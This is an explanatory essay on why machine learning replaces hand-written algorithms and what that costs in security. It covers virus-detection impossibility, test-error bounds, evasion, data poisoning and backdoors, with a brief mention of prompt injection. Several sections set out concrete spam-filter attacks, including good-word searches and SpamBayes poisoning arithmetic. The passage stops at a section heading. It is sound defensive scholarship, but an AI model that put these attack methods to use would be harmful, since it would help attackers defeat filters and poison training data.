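# Why machine learning is used where no satisfactory algorithm exists, and what it costs in security

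## Why some tasks have no satisfactory algorithm, and what training offers instead

In machine learning, people supply examples of the behaviour they want from a program, and a computer adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs fit the examples. Spam filters, speech recognition, machine translation and chatbots all depend on this method. The older way to make software is to write the rules by hand. People can read hand-written rules, test them one at a time and correct the one that is wrong. Engineers give up these advantages only for some tasks, and the loss matters most when someone is trying to make the software fail.

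An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that turns an input into an output, such as the school method of long division. A specification states the correct output for every allowed input, precisely enough to check a program against. The specification for sorting numbers is that the output contains the same numbers as the input, in ascending order, and dozens of different algorithms meet it. An algorithm counts as satisfactory if people wrote it by hand and it does its task accurately, quickly and cheaply enough to use. Conventional software follows instructions that people or tools wrote and that people can inspect, whereas a learned system's behaviour comes from parameters, the numbers that a training procedure has fitted to data. Most products mix the two. A phone's camera app, for example, is mostly conventional code but includes a learned face detector.

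### Four reasons to train a program instead of writing one

A task can lack a specification, or it can have a perfect one and still lack a usable algorithm. Engineers turn to learning for four reasons:

- Nobody can specify the task. People recognise a friend's face at once, but they cannot write down which patterns of light and dark make it that face.
- The definition keeps changing. This year's spam does not look like last year's, partly because spammers rewrite whatever the filters catch.
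- An exact method is impossible or too slow. No program can detect every computer virus without error.
- A method exists and works, but a learned one performs better. A hand-written database index always finds the right record, and a learned index can sometimes find it faster.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in the standard textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, group driving, speech recognition and image understanding as tasks that people do every day but cannot turn into a well-defined program through introspection. In his lecture slides *Introduction To Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz writes of vision that "we know to detect objects but have no idea how we do it". Someone who could state what makes an image show a face would already have most of the program. Without that statement, the only standard for a correct answer is a set of images that people have labelled, and it covers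 only those images.

Spam filtering is difficult for a different reason. A person can describe current spam fairly well, but spam changes, and a program written from that description does not change with it. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give handwriting as a parallel, since it varies from one user to the next. In both cases, retraining on new examples takes less work than rewriting rules, which is much of the appeal of statistical spam filters.

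The effort of writing and maintaining rules can also be enough to rule out a hand-written method. *When to use Machine Learning* (Kästner, 2024), a chapter for software engineers, uses Geoff Hulten's category of "big" problems, where a rule-based program is conceivable but would be too large for anyone to maintain. Kästner's example is music recommendation. A team could write rules about which listeners like which artists, but there are too many artists and tracks, and the rules would conflict and need exceptions. In the early years of the internet, people curated directories of websites by hand, but the effort did not scale.

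Kästner is at least as interested in when not to use machine learning. He prefers a hand-coded algorithm wherever one will do, even a crude one. For example, a streaming service could recommend the most popular songs by artists the subscriber already plays. He advises against learning altogether where correctness is essential and a specification exists, as in accounting totals and the transmission of control signals in an aircraft. This advice is hard to reconcile with the fourth reason on the list, because a task with a working exact method usually has a specification. Replacing the exact method makes sense only if mistakes do little harm, or if conventional code around the learned part can catch them.

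### Cohen's proof that no program detects every virus

The third reason, that a clearly defined task may have no algorithm at all, is surprising and needs more explanation. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly altered. In five trials on a working Unix system, Cohen's virus gained full control in under an hour each time. He then proved that no detector can tell viruses from all other programs.

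The argument takes a few lines. Suppose someone offers a procedure D that accepts any program and always outputs, correctly, "virus" or "not a virus". Now write a program, call it CV, that contains D and does the following:

1. It runs D on CV, that is, on itself.
2. If the output is "virus", it infects nothing.
3. If the output is "not a virus", it infects another program.

If D outputs "virus", CV never infects anything, and if D outputs "not a virus", CV infects. D is wrong in both cases. The same construction produces a CV for any candidate detector, however clever, so no such D exists.

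Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, also shows that perfect virus detection is impossible, using the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. Evans takes any program P, redirects its file operations to temporary copies so that P itself can infect nothing, and adds an infection step at the end. The modified program is a virus if and only if P finishes, so a perfect virus detector would solve the halting problem. The same difficulty affects almost any question about what a program will do, so choosing a different definition of bad behaviour does not help.

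Defining malware is also a problem in practice. Under Cohen's definition, a compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus. Evans points out that a program which replaces the advertisements on web pages could be malware or an ad blocker the owner installed on purpose. So anyone building a general malware detector lacks both a specification and an exact method.

The theorem rules out less than it might seem to. It assumes unlimited memory, whereas on a real machine one could in principle simulate a program until some state of the memory repeats. This doesn't help in practice, because even 16 kilobytes of memory have 2 to the power of 131,072 possible states. More usefully, the theorem excludes only a detector that is right about every program, so a detector can still be right nearly always. Cohen saw this and suggested accepting some false alarms and some misses in order to catch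 many viruses, for instance by reporting any behaviour that is rare in normal use. He also saw that an attacker who knows the threshold can keep the virus's activity below it. His simplest detector looked for the string 1234567 on the first line of a file, and a virus that starts with 123456 instead gets past it.

An algorithm can also be unsatisfactory because it is too slow. Diomidis Spinellis proved that reliably detecting some realistic viruses is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method whose running time grows only as a polynomial in the size of the input.

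A learned detector is also a program, so Cohen's proof applies to it too. Training cannot remove the errors, but it can make them rarer on the files that people actually receive, which makes it worthwhile. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observe that companies often deploy statistical malware detectors assuming that a motivated attacker can fool them. The detectors catch known families of malware from unsophisticated attackers, or route suspicious files to the right analyst.

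### What training does

Andrej Karpathy's essay *Software 2.0* (2017), written while he was head of AI at the carmaker Tesla, is the best-known description of this change in method. He uses "Software 1.0" to mean code that a programmer writes line by line. Software 2.0 is the weights of a neural network, typically millions of numbers, which would be impractical to write by hand. The programmer supplies a dataset and an architecture, which is a rough skeleton of the program with the numbers left blank, and the computer searches for numbers that work. Karpathy treats the dataset and architecture as source code, and training as compiling them into a running program.

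His argument for the change is that, for a large share of real problems, collecting examples of the right behaviour is much easier than writing the program. He expected learning to take over wherever the program is not obvious but people can easily and repeatedly measure how well a candidate does. He returned to this need for measurement in 2025, calling it verifiability. By then he had also added "Software 3.0", in which people program a large language model in English, according to the summary of his talk in *Karpathy* (Trencseni, 2025).

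The search has a precise goal. Suppose there are m training examples, each an input x with its correct output y, and let h be the program that results from one particular setting of the parameters. A loss function ℓ gives a number for how bad an output is. Training looks for the parameters that make this quantity small:

average loss = (1/m) × [ ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(h(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(h(xₘ), yₘ) ]

If ℓ is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the fraction of training examples that h gets wrong. Neural networks usually need a smoother loss, because training makes many small changes to the parameters, each in a direction that lowers the loss. A small change usually leaves the number of mistakes the same, so that number rarely shows which direction is better.

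The formula is an average over the collected examples. Inputs outside this set do not contribute to the average, and every example has the same weight unless the designer decides otherwise. The formula therefore cannot serve as a specification, which covers every allowed input.

A program can also easily get a low average error on the training examples by memorising them. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a spam filter that memorises every message a user has marked as spam and lets everything else through. It makes no mistakes on past messages but is nearly useless on new ones, a failure called overfitting. They also give a numerical example in which a program must predict from colour and softness whether a papaya is tasty, and exactly half of all papayas are. A program that stores the papayas it has seen and labels every other one "not tasty" has a training error of zero and a true error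 of one half.

### What a test on held-out examples can guarantee

The usual check against overfitting is to keep some examples out of training and count the errors on those. Call the source of typical inputs D, the training distribution. Training examples and test examples both come from it. The true error of a program is the probability that it gives a wrong output on an input drawn at random from D. Nobody can compute this number directly, because nobody knows D. But the error rate on m fresh examples is an estimate of it, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far the estimate is likely to be off. For any small δ, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of test examples,

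true error ≤ test error + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

If a system gets 100 of 10,000 test inputs wrong, its test error is 1%. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.00. Dividing by 20,000 gives 0.00015, whose square root is 0.0122, so with 95% confidence the true error is below about 2.2%. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David state a two-sided version of the bound, which also limits how far the test can overstate the error. It uses ln(2/δ) and gives about 2.4%. Both figures are cautious because the margin from Hoeffding's inequality does not depend on how rare the errors were in the test. An exact binomial calculation puts the limit near 1.2%.

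The calculation doesn't depend on how the program works, which is a large part of why learning is usable at all. A team that has no idea why a network gives the outputs it does can still measure how often they are wrong and attach a confidence to the measurement. This kind of result is called an average-case guarantee, a bound on how often a system errs on inputs from a given distribution.

The guarantee depends on conditions that people often break. The team must choose the program before looking at the test examples. If it tries 1,000 candidates and keeps whichever does best on the same 10,000 inputs, the term ln(1/δ) becomes ln(1,000/δ), and the team can claim only that a winner with 1% test error has a true error below about 3.2%. The test inputs must also be independent draws from D, and the inputs that arrive later must come from D too.

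An attacker breaks that last condition on purpose. The bound limits the probability that the program is wrong on an input drawn from D. It does not limit how many inputs the program gets wrong, or how much work it takes to find one. An input that never occurs under D does not affect the true error, even if the program gets it wrong. A worst-case guarantee would have to hold for every allowed input, including one that an attacker chose, so it would require the program to make no errors at all. A programmer can prove this for a sorting program, but nobody can even state precisely what it would mean for a face recogniser.

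Gilmer and colleagues illustrate the gap with what they call the test set attack, in which an attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until one fails. Against a system with a 1% error rate, an attacker who can make 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success. Better accuracy slows this attack but does not make the system safe. In earlier work on an artificial dataset with many dimensions, Gilmer and others found that an attacker could reliably find errors in a model whose test error was below one in a hundred million. A test on 10,000 inputs would almost certainly have shown no errors. Nobody had shown that image data obey an equally tight relation between test error and the distance to the nearest mistake, but the result does show that a model can have a tiny error rate and still be easy to attack.

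Measuring "adversarial robustness" only partly closes the gap. Researchers usually take random test inputs, let an attack program make limited changes to each, and report how often the model then errs. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this error rate is again an average over D. The score is also too favourable if the attack program misses a harmful change.

### Errors that violate no rule

Learned systems are hard to secure because they lack a specification, though their behavior is mostly not unpredictable or random. Once training stops, the parameters stay fixed, and a trained network often gives the same output for the same input. Karpathy counts regularity among the advantages of Software 2.0, since each run of a typical network performs the same number of operations and has almost no chance of falling into an endless loop. Some systems add randomness deliberately, as chatbots do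 when they pick among likely next words. Repeatability can help an attacker, because an input that worked once will probably work again.

If an accounting program adds up a column of figures and gets the total wrong, anyone can show that it violates its specification, which is the rules of arithmetic. A programmer can find the faulty lines and write a patch that corrects every input affected by the same fault. When a face recogniser mistakes a stranger in an odd pair of glasses for an employee, everybody agrees that the answer is wrong, but it is hard to name the rule that the system broke or the line that someone should fix. The developer promised at most a low error rate on typical photographs, the rate is still low, and the arithmetic inside the network was correct.

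Programmers also fix a network differently from handwritten code. When a network fails on a rare or difficult case, Karpathy writes, they add more labelled examples of that case and retrain it. This often works, but the new examples improve the network only on similar cases, by an amount nobody can predict, and retraining can change outputs that used to be right.

Plenty of conventional software also has only a vague written specification, or none, and patches introduce faults of their own. But when someone reports a bug in such software, people can usually agree on what the program should have done for that whole class of inputs, and somebody can read the code. Kästner finds it hard even to define correctness for a learned system, so he advises using learning only where the application can tolerate mistakes or where something outside the model limits the harm. For example, a doctor can order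 a biopsy to check a model's prediction before operating.

Karpathy described the choice as one between a 90% accurate model that people understand and a 99% accurate model that they do not. The second is clearly better for most purposes. This is much less clear when an attacker can choose the inputs, because both percentages are averages over typical inputs.

### Three kinds of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning systems. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes how systems built statistically from data are open to attacks that traditional software does not face, in addition to all the ordinary ones. They therefore have a larger attack surface, meaning more points at which an attacker can influence the system or learn something from it.

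An adversarial input is designed to make a system err while it is in use. NIST calls this evasion, and it happens outside laboratories. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me, which several US states used to check claims for unemployment benefits, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification steps with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Federal prosecutors later said that a man using various wigs had got fake driving licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Researchers also identified 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used no mathematics, only cropping images, blurring them or masking parts of them.

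Data poisoning changes what a system learns by adding or altering training data. Researchers demonstrated it in 2006 against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and in 2008 against a spam filter. In a variant called a backdoor, the attacker plants a pattern in some training examples and later puts that pattern into an input to trigger an error. In Karpathy's comparison, the dataset is the source code, so anyone who can add to the dataset can edit the source code. Conventional software projects guard against malicious edits by having people read each change, which is hard to do with millions of examples.

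Data leakage is the recovery of information about the training data from a system's outputs or timing. NIST covers it under privacy attacks. An attacker may want to find out whether a given person's record was in the training set (membership inference) or to reconstruct the record itself. Even membership inference can do harm when the data is medical. Cryptographic protection during training does not prevent leakage, because an attacker can still extract the information afterwards by querying the finished model and studying its answers.

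The taxonomy has other entries, such as queries that make a model use excessive time or energy. For language models, it includes prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text in material the model reads and the model follows that text as an instruction.

Gilmer and colleagues argue, against the usual way of talking about adversarial inputs, that learned classifiers are not the only ones that can be fooled. An attacker can also design inputs that defeat a hand-written classifier, and Cohen's scanner for the string 1234567 is a clear example. Camouflage and disguises fool people, as do some of the images that researchers altered to fool neural networks, when people have little time to look. Gilmer and colleagues see this as an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once somebody optimises against it.

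The objection is sound, and it considerably narrows the case against learning. No hand-written method for recognising faces ever had a worst-case guarantee, so learning did not give one up. Learning loses a guarantee only where it replaces a method that had one. Two other differences between learned and hand-written systems remain. First, Gilmer and colleagues themselves say that learned functions can fail in counterintuitive ways that do not follow the historical patterns of human or software failure, and that error on held-out data need not reveal these failures. Second, poisoning, unlike adversarial inputs, is specific to systems that learn.

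### Threat models

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the model and its training data, from black-box attackers, who can do little more than send inputs and look at the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall somewhere between. Even with black-box access, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to find an input that a classifier gets wrong.

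What the attacker can change varies even more from case to case, as examples from Gilmer and colleagues show. A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match must keep the fight watchable, but he can crop the picture or add an obvious border because his viewers want him to succeed. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement but can write the message from scratch. A thief who uses a fake face to unlock a stolen phone may have no one watching, so the face doesn't need to look natural. Most of the research on defences that they surveyed in 2018 instead assumed that an attacker starts from a randomly chosen input and can change it only very slightly. They could not find a compelling example of a real product or service where an attacker would have to make changes too small for a person to notice.

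The order of moves also matters. If the attacker commits first, the defender can collect samples of the attack and train on them. If the defender commits first, the attacker can study the defence and design an attack to get around it, called an adaptive attack. Defences have a poor record against adaptive attacks. The NIST report cites one team that used them to get around 13 published defences, and describes a longer history of researchers testing defences against weak attackers and then seeing stronger ones break them. A few approaches have held up better, including training on adversarial inputs with their correct labels, but that usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs.

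Designers of cryptographic systems can often prove security under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues write in their NIST report that no comparable information-theoretic proofs exist for the widely used learning algorithms, and that results have begun to show limits on what common defences could achieve. Developers therefore adopt most defences because they seem to work in practice, and the report warns that new attack techniques may defeat many of them.

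## Spam filtering: rules, learned filters and the attacks on them

Spammers were attacking learned filters for profit by the early 2000s, so email has one of the longest records of what such attacks achieve. Spam filtering also has no specification, because spam is mail that the recipient does not want, and recipients differ. A linguist may want a conference announcement that an accountant would delete.

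A filter can let spam through or block a legitimate message (a false positive). Graham (2002) estimates in *A Plan for Spam* that, for most users, a false positive is about ten times as bad as letting spam through. Someone who trusts the filter may never check the spam folder and find the lost message.

### Why keyword rules and blocklists fell short

Paul Graham, a programmer, spent about six months writing spam-filtering rules by hand before he tried anything else. Most spam was easy to catch, and just looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with 1.2% false positives. But the last few percent were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail.

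Spammers also responded to the rules by changing how they spelled blocked words. In Computerworld's *Uh-oh*, John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, explained that a filter blocking "Viagra" does not match "V1agra" or "V i a g r a", though any reader understands both. The filter's author can add a rule for each new spelling, but the spammer can think of another in seconds.

Blocklists of known senders have the same weakness. A spammer can move to a new address or send through a hijacked mail server, and blocking that server also blocks its owner's ordinary mail. Some filters stored a checksum (a short fingerprint computed from the text) of each known spam message. Graham expected spammers to respond by filling in a template with different words each time, so that no two messages would match.

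### Counting words

Graham then tried statistics. His program counted how often each word, including those in headers and formatting code, occurred in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. From these counts, it calculated the probability that a message containing a given word was spam. Graham doubled the counts from legitimate mail to reduce false positives. For a new message, the program combined the fifteen probabilities furthest from a neutral 0.5 and treated the message as spam if the result was above 0.9.

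The filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate ones. It also used evidence that Graham would not have thought of, such as the code "ff0000", which makes text bright red and was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. Altered spellings such as "V1agra" stopped being much of a problem, because they almost never appear in legitimate mail. Once a few messages containing such a spelling are in the training data, it is stronger evidence of spam than the normal spelling.

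These error rates come from Graham's own mail, filtered using counts from that same mail. He intended each user to have a separate filter based on their own messages. Many of his legitimate messages mentioned the programming language Lisp and none of his spam did, so the word was strong evidence that a message was legitimate.

Graham was not the first to try the method. His *Better Bayesian Filtering* discusses two papers from 1998, the better of which described a filter that caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives. Graham's own filter caught 99.5% with under 0.03%. According to *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy* (Yerazunis, 2004), such filters were standard by January 2004, and most of them levelled off at 99.9% accuracy.

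### How added words defeat the arithmetic

Most of these filters use some version of a method called naive Bayes. It starts from the prior odds, the ratio of spam to legitimate mail before anyone has looked at the message, and multiplies them by one number for each word:

odds of spam = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Here rᵢ is the share of spam messages that contain word i, divided by the share of legitimate messages that contain it. The method is "naive" because it assumes that, within spam and within legitimate mail, each word occurs independently of the others. The assumption is false, but it lets a program learn every ratio just by counting.

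Suppose that spam and legitimate mail are equally common, so the prior odds of spam are 1 to 1. A message contains one word that is 20 times as common in spam and another that is 3 times as common. The odds become 1 × 20 × 3, or 60 to 1, which is a 98% probability of spam. The spammer then adds ten words that are each twice as common in legitimate mail. Each word halves the odds, so together they divide the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The odds fall to 60/1,024, or about 1 to 17, which is a probability below 6%, and the message passes the filter.

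A spammer can add innocent words to an advertisement without changing the sales pitch. The filter multiplies word probabilities regardless of context, so ten words from a letter about a family dinner count in full even at the bottom of an advertisement for pills. Graham's limit of fifteen words makes mildly innocent words less useful to a spammer, but strongly innocent ones still work. One advertisement got through his filter by luck because it contained "perl", "python" and "morris", the surname of a friend.

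### Finding the right words

Graham argued in December 2002 that spammers could not do this on purpose, because the most innocent words in a person's mail are their friends' names and the words they use at work, which a stranger does not know.

In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) describes testing Bayesian poisoning on POPFile in 2004. When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the copies got through. He then sent 10,000 copies to a single user, each with random words and a remote image that notified him if the message had arrived. Whenever one got through, he trained a second filter on the words in it. This gave him a small set of words that could get the spam delivered. The attack was impractical, and a mail program can stop it by not loading remote images.

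The words that worked included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". The mailing-list post *spam classification breaker* speculates that Graham-Cumming had once attended a conference there. It also describes an easier trick, which its writer had rarely seen. The spammer replies to something the victim posted in public and quotes it in full, which fills the message with the victim's own vocabulary. But this takes more work than sending one message to millions of people, and the result is a poor advertisement.

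A large mail service's shared filter is easier to attack than one person's filter. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek attacked filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Each user had labelled too few messages to train a personal filter, so everyone shared one. A shared filter removes much of the protection Graham was counting on, and a spammer with an account on the service can send test messages to it and see which ones are marked as spam.

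Lowd and Meek compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter, which also gives every word a weight but chooses the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. They estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the currently blocked spam past each filter.

| How the attacker finds words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy | Test messages sent |
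|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing public texts with public spam | 112 words | 149 words | none |
| Testing, and keeping the first good words | 59 words | 20 words | 3,083 and 4,262 |
| Testing, and searching for the best words | 29 words | 9 words | 61,982 and 68,987 |

To test words, the attacker first needs a message that the filter only just blocks. He gets one by changing a legitimate message one word at a time until the filter rejects it. Then he adds dictionary words to it one by one, and any word that gets the message accepted is a good word. Untested random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already using them.

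The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but nine well-chosen words were enough to defeat it. Some of its accuracy came from large weights on a few words, which are the words most useful to an attacker. Limiting the weights forced attackers to use 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to defeat than naive Bayes.

The only effective defence that Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. The best-word attack made the naive Bayes filter block 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter over 99% less. After Lowd and Meek retrained both filters on 5,000 newer messages, including spam disguised in this way, both blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. In this experiment, the spammer could not search for new words after the retraining. Lowd and Meek write that they assume, "and hope!", that a filter can retrain faster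 than spammers can find new words.

### Retraining as a second way in

A filter that retrains on incoming mail learns from messages that spammers wrote. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues used this for a data poisoning attack meant to get legitimate mail blocked. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words. The recipient correctly marks them as spam, and when the filter retrains, it learns to treat those words as evidence of spam.

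Their target was SpamBayes, a free filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times. Leaving out a small correction for rare words, its score for a word is

score = s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam messages containing the word and h is the share of legitimate messages containing it. Suppose the training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and a client's name appears in ten of the legitimate ones and in no spam. Its score is 0, as innocent as possible. Now add 101 attack messages that all contain the name. The share s becomes 101/5,101, or about 2%, while h is still 0.2%, so the score jumps to about 0.91. Common words move much less, but a lot of the vocabulary that identifies legitimate mail is rare.

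Nelson and colleagues ran the attack on messages from a public collection built around the email archive of the energy company Enron. They put 90,000 words from Usenet discussion groups into each attack message. With control of 1% of the training messages, the attacker made the filter classify 36% of legitimate mail as spam or "unsure". Most people would then turn the filter off and see all the spam as well. The 1% figure somewhat understates the size of the attack, because the messages were so long. At 2% of the messages, the attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined.

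They also tested a narrower attack, in which a company wants to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid. It sends spam containing words it expects in the bid, such as the rival's name and products. When the attacker guessed 30% of the target's words correctly and added 300 such messages to a training set of 5,000, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the 20 target messages.

One of the two defences tests each message before training on it. The program trains a small filter with the message and another without it, and compares how many of 50 known messages each gets wrong. In a small experiment, this caught every dictionary attack message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It did not work against the attack on a single bid, because that attack harms only a message that has not arrived yet. The other defence adjusted the score thresholds to compensate for the attack.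 It kept legitimate mail out of the spam category but left almost all spam marked "unsure".

Spammers do not seem to have used this attack at the time. In *interesting paper*, a message about the study to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) noted that the attack resembled one published in 2004 and that he had not seen spammers using it. Graham-Cumming had tried a different kind of poisoning, in which many one-word spam messages make every other spam word look rarer. It took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages delivered. He concluded that poisoning was real but either impractical or possible to defeat. That conclusion is reasonable for bulk advertising but less reassuring for the rigged bid, where the attacker needs to hide only one message and may gain a whole contract.

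### Filtering as a game

If spammers and filter designers keep adapting to each other, a designer could try to predict the spammer's next move. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) were the first to model this formally as a game, in *Adversarial Classification*. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper with the same main title, calls their approach pioneering.

Both players have gains and losses. In the simplest version, the spammer gains 20 points for each spam message delivered and loses 1 point for each word added, so he will add up to 20 words. He looks for the fewest added words that will get the message past a naive Bayes filter. The filter's designer knows this and can calculate which disguised messages the spammer would produce. When a message arrives, the improved filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into this exact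 text. If the total is high enough, it blocks the message even if the words look innocent.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on mail from a linguistics list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages without an attack and all 481 when the spammer could add words. The improved filter missed 93 under the same attack, and its false positives fell from two to none. It was less likely to block legitimate mail that looked like undisguised spam, because a clever spammer would have disguised the message.

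These results assume that each player knows the other's costs, that the spammer knows the original filter completely, and that he does not know the designer has changed it. Lowd and Meek called this unrealistic. It also favors the defender, who moves last.

When Dalvi and colleagues let the game continue, it never stabilized. Spammers added the most innocent words, and the retrained filter stopped treating those words as innocent. Spammers then dropped them, the words came to look innocent again, and the cycle repeated. The contest also continued in practice. Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, complained that machine learning had turned into a cat-and-mouse game between spammers and filter authors, which he and others had expected statistical filters to prevent.

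### What mail services use now

Large providers now check more than the words in a message. Gmail uses published standards to check whether a message comes from the domain it names. With SPF, a domain's owner lists the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending system adds a cryptographic signature, and DMARC ties these checks to the address the reader sees. These checks can be specified exactly, because a server is either on the list or not, and a signature either verifies or fails.

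Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* requires anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts to authenticate them and make unsubscribing easy. In November 2025 Google began enforcing the rules more strictly, with temporary and permanent rejections. Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) describes earlier enforcement as piecemeal. A rejected sender receives an error code for the requirement that failed, such as SPF. This is a clearer explanation than a word-counting filter can give, and it lets the sender fix the problem.

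A provider can count the complaints about a sender exactly, but a reputation based on that count is only a rough guide to whether the sender's next message is spam.

Learned models handle what remains. *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) describes a large language model that Google trained on spam, phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and malware. It blocked 20% more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times as many user reports each day. When Gmail flags a risky message, a second model evaluates hundreds of signals and selects which protections to apply. Some systems also remove messages that have already reached the inbox, which Microsoft (2026) describes as an increasingly critical backstop.

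Google has put Gmail's block rate at more than 99.9% for years, most recently for phishing and malware in *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025). Google also says in *Email that keeps your private information safe* that Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute. At that volume, a miss rate of 0.1% would let through about 14 million a day. The 99.9% figure also doesn't count legitimate messages wrongly marked as spam.

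The *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) measured both kinds of error for eleven other products in May 2026, using 97,781 spam messages and 1,177 legitimate ones. Nine products caught between 99.385% and 99.988% of the spam and blocked none of the legitimate messages. The open-source filter Rspamd caught 68% of the spam and blocked 3.31% of the legitimate messages. The strong results may overstate the industry's performance, since half of the vendors tested chose to keep their results private. Zero errors in 1,177 messages is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false positive rate as high as about one in 400.

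The same review describes phishing that passed the exact checks. These checks verify where a message came from, so they can pass mail that a criminal sends through a legitimate system. One message passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC because it came from a company's own system, probably through a hijacked Microsoft 365 business account. The text was a short request to process a purchase order, and the dangerous link was inside an attached Word document. Another attacker sent a fake warning about a suspended web domain through the notification system of Jira, a widely used business tool, so the message carried a valid signature from Jira's maker.

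Graham predicted in 2002 that filters would force spammers to write bland notes with little more than a link. The purchase order closely fits that description.

### Why learned filters remained worth using

Keyword rules had no worst-case guarantee, so replacing them with learned filters did not sacrifice one. The learned filters had much lower error rates and could be updated by retraining. Their mistakes also usually do little harm. A missed advertisement takes a second to delete, and users can recover a blocked message if they check the spam folder.

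Bulk spam also depends on average results, and learned filters perform well on average. Graham estimated that spam gets at best 15 responses per million messages. If a filter blocks 99.9%, a spammer needs to send at least about 67 million messages to get one response. Adding good words can improve his odds, but finding them takes test messages, they lose their value when the provider retrains the filter, and a diluted pitch sells less. Lowd and Meek thought it would be reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million spam messages delivered, but that even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts. Graham hoped that good filters would make spammers give up, but that has not happened.

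Unlike a bulk spammer, an attacker who wants one company's payroll password may need only one message to get through. Even an excellent filter can let a few through. In the 2026 test, Bitdefender's product missed 7 of about 11,000 messages with links to phishing or malware sites.

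## Recognising objects in images

A program receives a colour photograph as a list of numbers giving the brightness of red, green and blue at every pixel. Even a small photograph, with 224 pixels on each side, has 150,528 of these numbers. A pedestrian detector has to compute from them whether the photograph shows a pedestrian.

A single pixel is little help in detecting a pedestrian, because it can have any colour whether or not one is in the picture. When a pedestrian takes half a step to the left, thousands of pixel values change but the right answer stays the same. A programmer who listed cases, such as people in raincoats, in wheelchairs or half hidden by a parked van, would then have to define "raincoat" and "wheelchair" in terms of pixels, which is the same problem again.

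Until 2012 the best programs relied on features that engineers designed by hand. A feature is a quantity computed from the pixels that varies less than the pixels do. One well-known feature for finding pedestrians divides the picture into small cells and counts the edges running in each direction within each cell. These counts stay roughly the same when the light changes or the person moves slightly. Engineers then trained a classifier to recognise which combinations of counts indicated a person, so only the last step used learning.

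The turning point was the 2012 ImageNet contest. Entrants had about 1.2 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories, and their programs had five guesses at each test photograph. The best entry that used hand-designed features missed the right category 26.2% of the time. AlexNet, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton that learned every step from pixels to category, missed it 15.3% of the time. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) notes that networks were outperforming people on ImageNet by 2015.

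The networks also turned out to fail in a way that few people had expected.

### Adversarial images

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for very small changes that would make a network misclassify pictures it had classified correctly. On ImageNet, the changes were often too small for a person to see. Pictures altered in this way are called adversarial images, and they are the best-studied kind of adversarial input.

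The same altered picture often fooled other networks too, including ones with a different design or different training photographs. Because of this effect, called transfer, an attacker may not need access to the target network, since a picture that fools a substitute can also fool the target.

A network can classify nearly every test photograph of a dog correctly even though each photograph has a nearly identical image that the network puts in another class. Szegedy and colleagues suggested an analogy with fractions, which Tanay and Griffin work out in full. In it, a classifier that tells positive numbers from negative ones is right about every irrational number but wrong about every fraction. A real number drawn at random is almost certain to be irrational, so the classifier passes any random test. But there are fractions as close as you like to every number. The analogy shows that a classifier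 can have almost no errors on average and still have errors next to every input. It does not explain why training would produce such a classifier.

### Many small changes that add up

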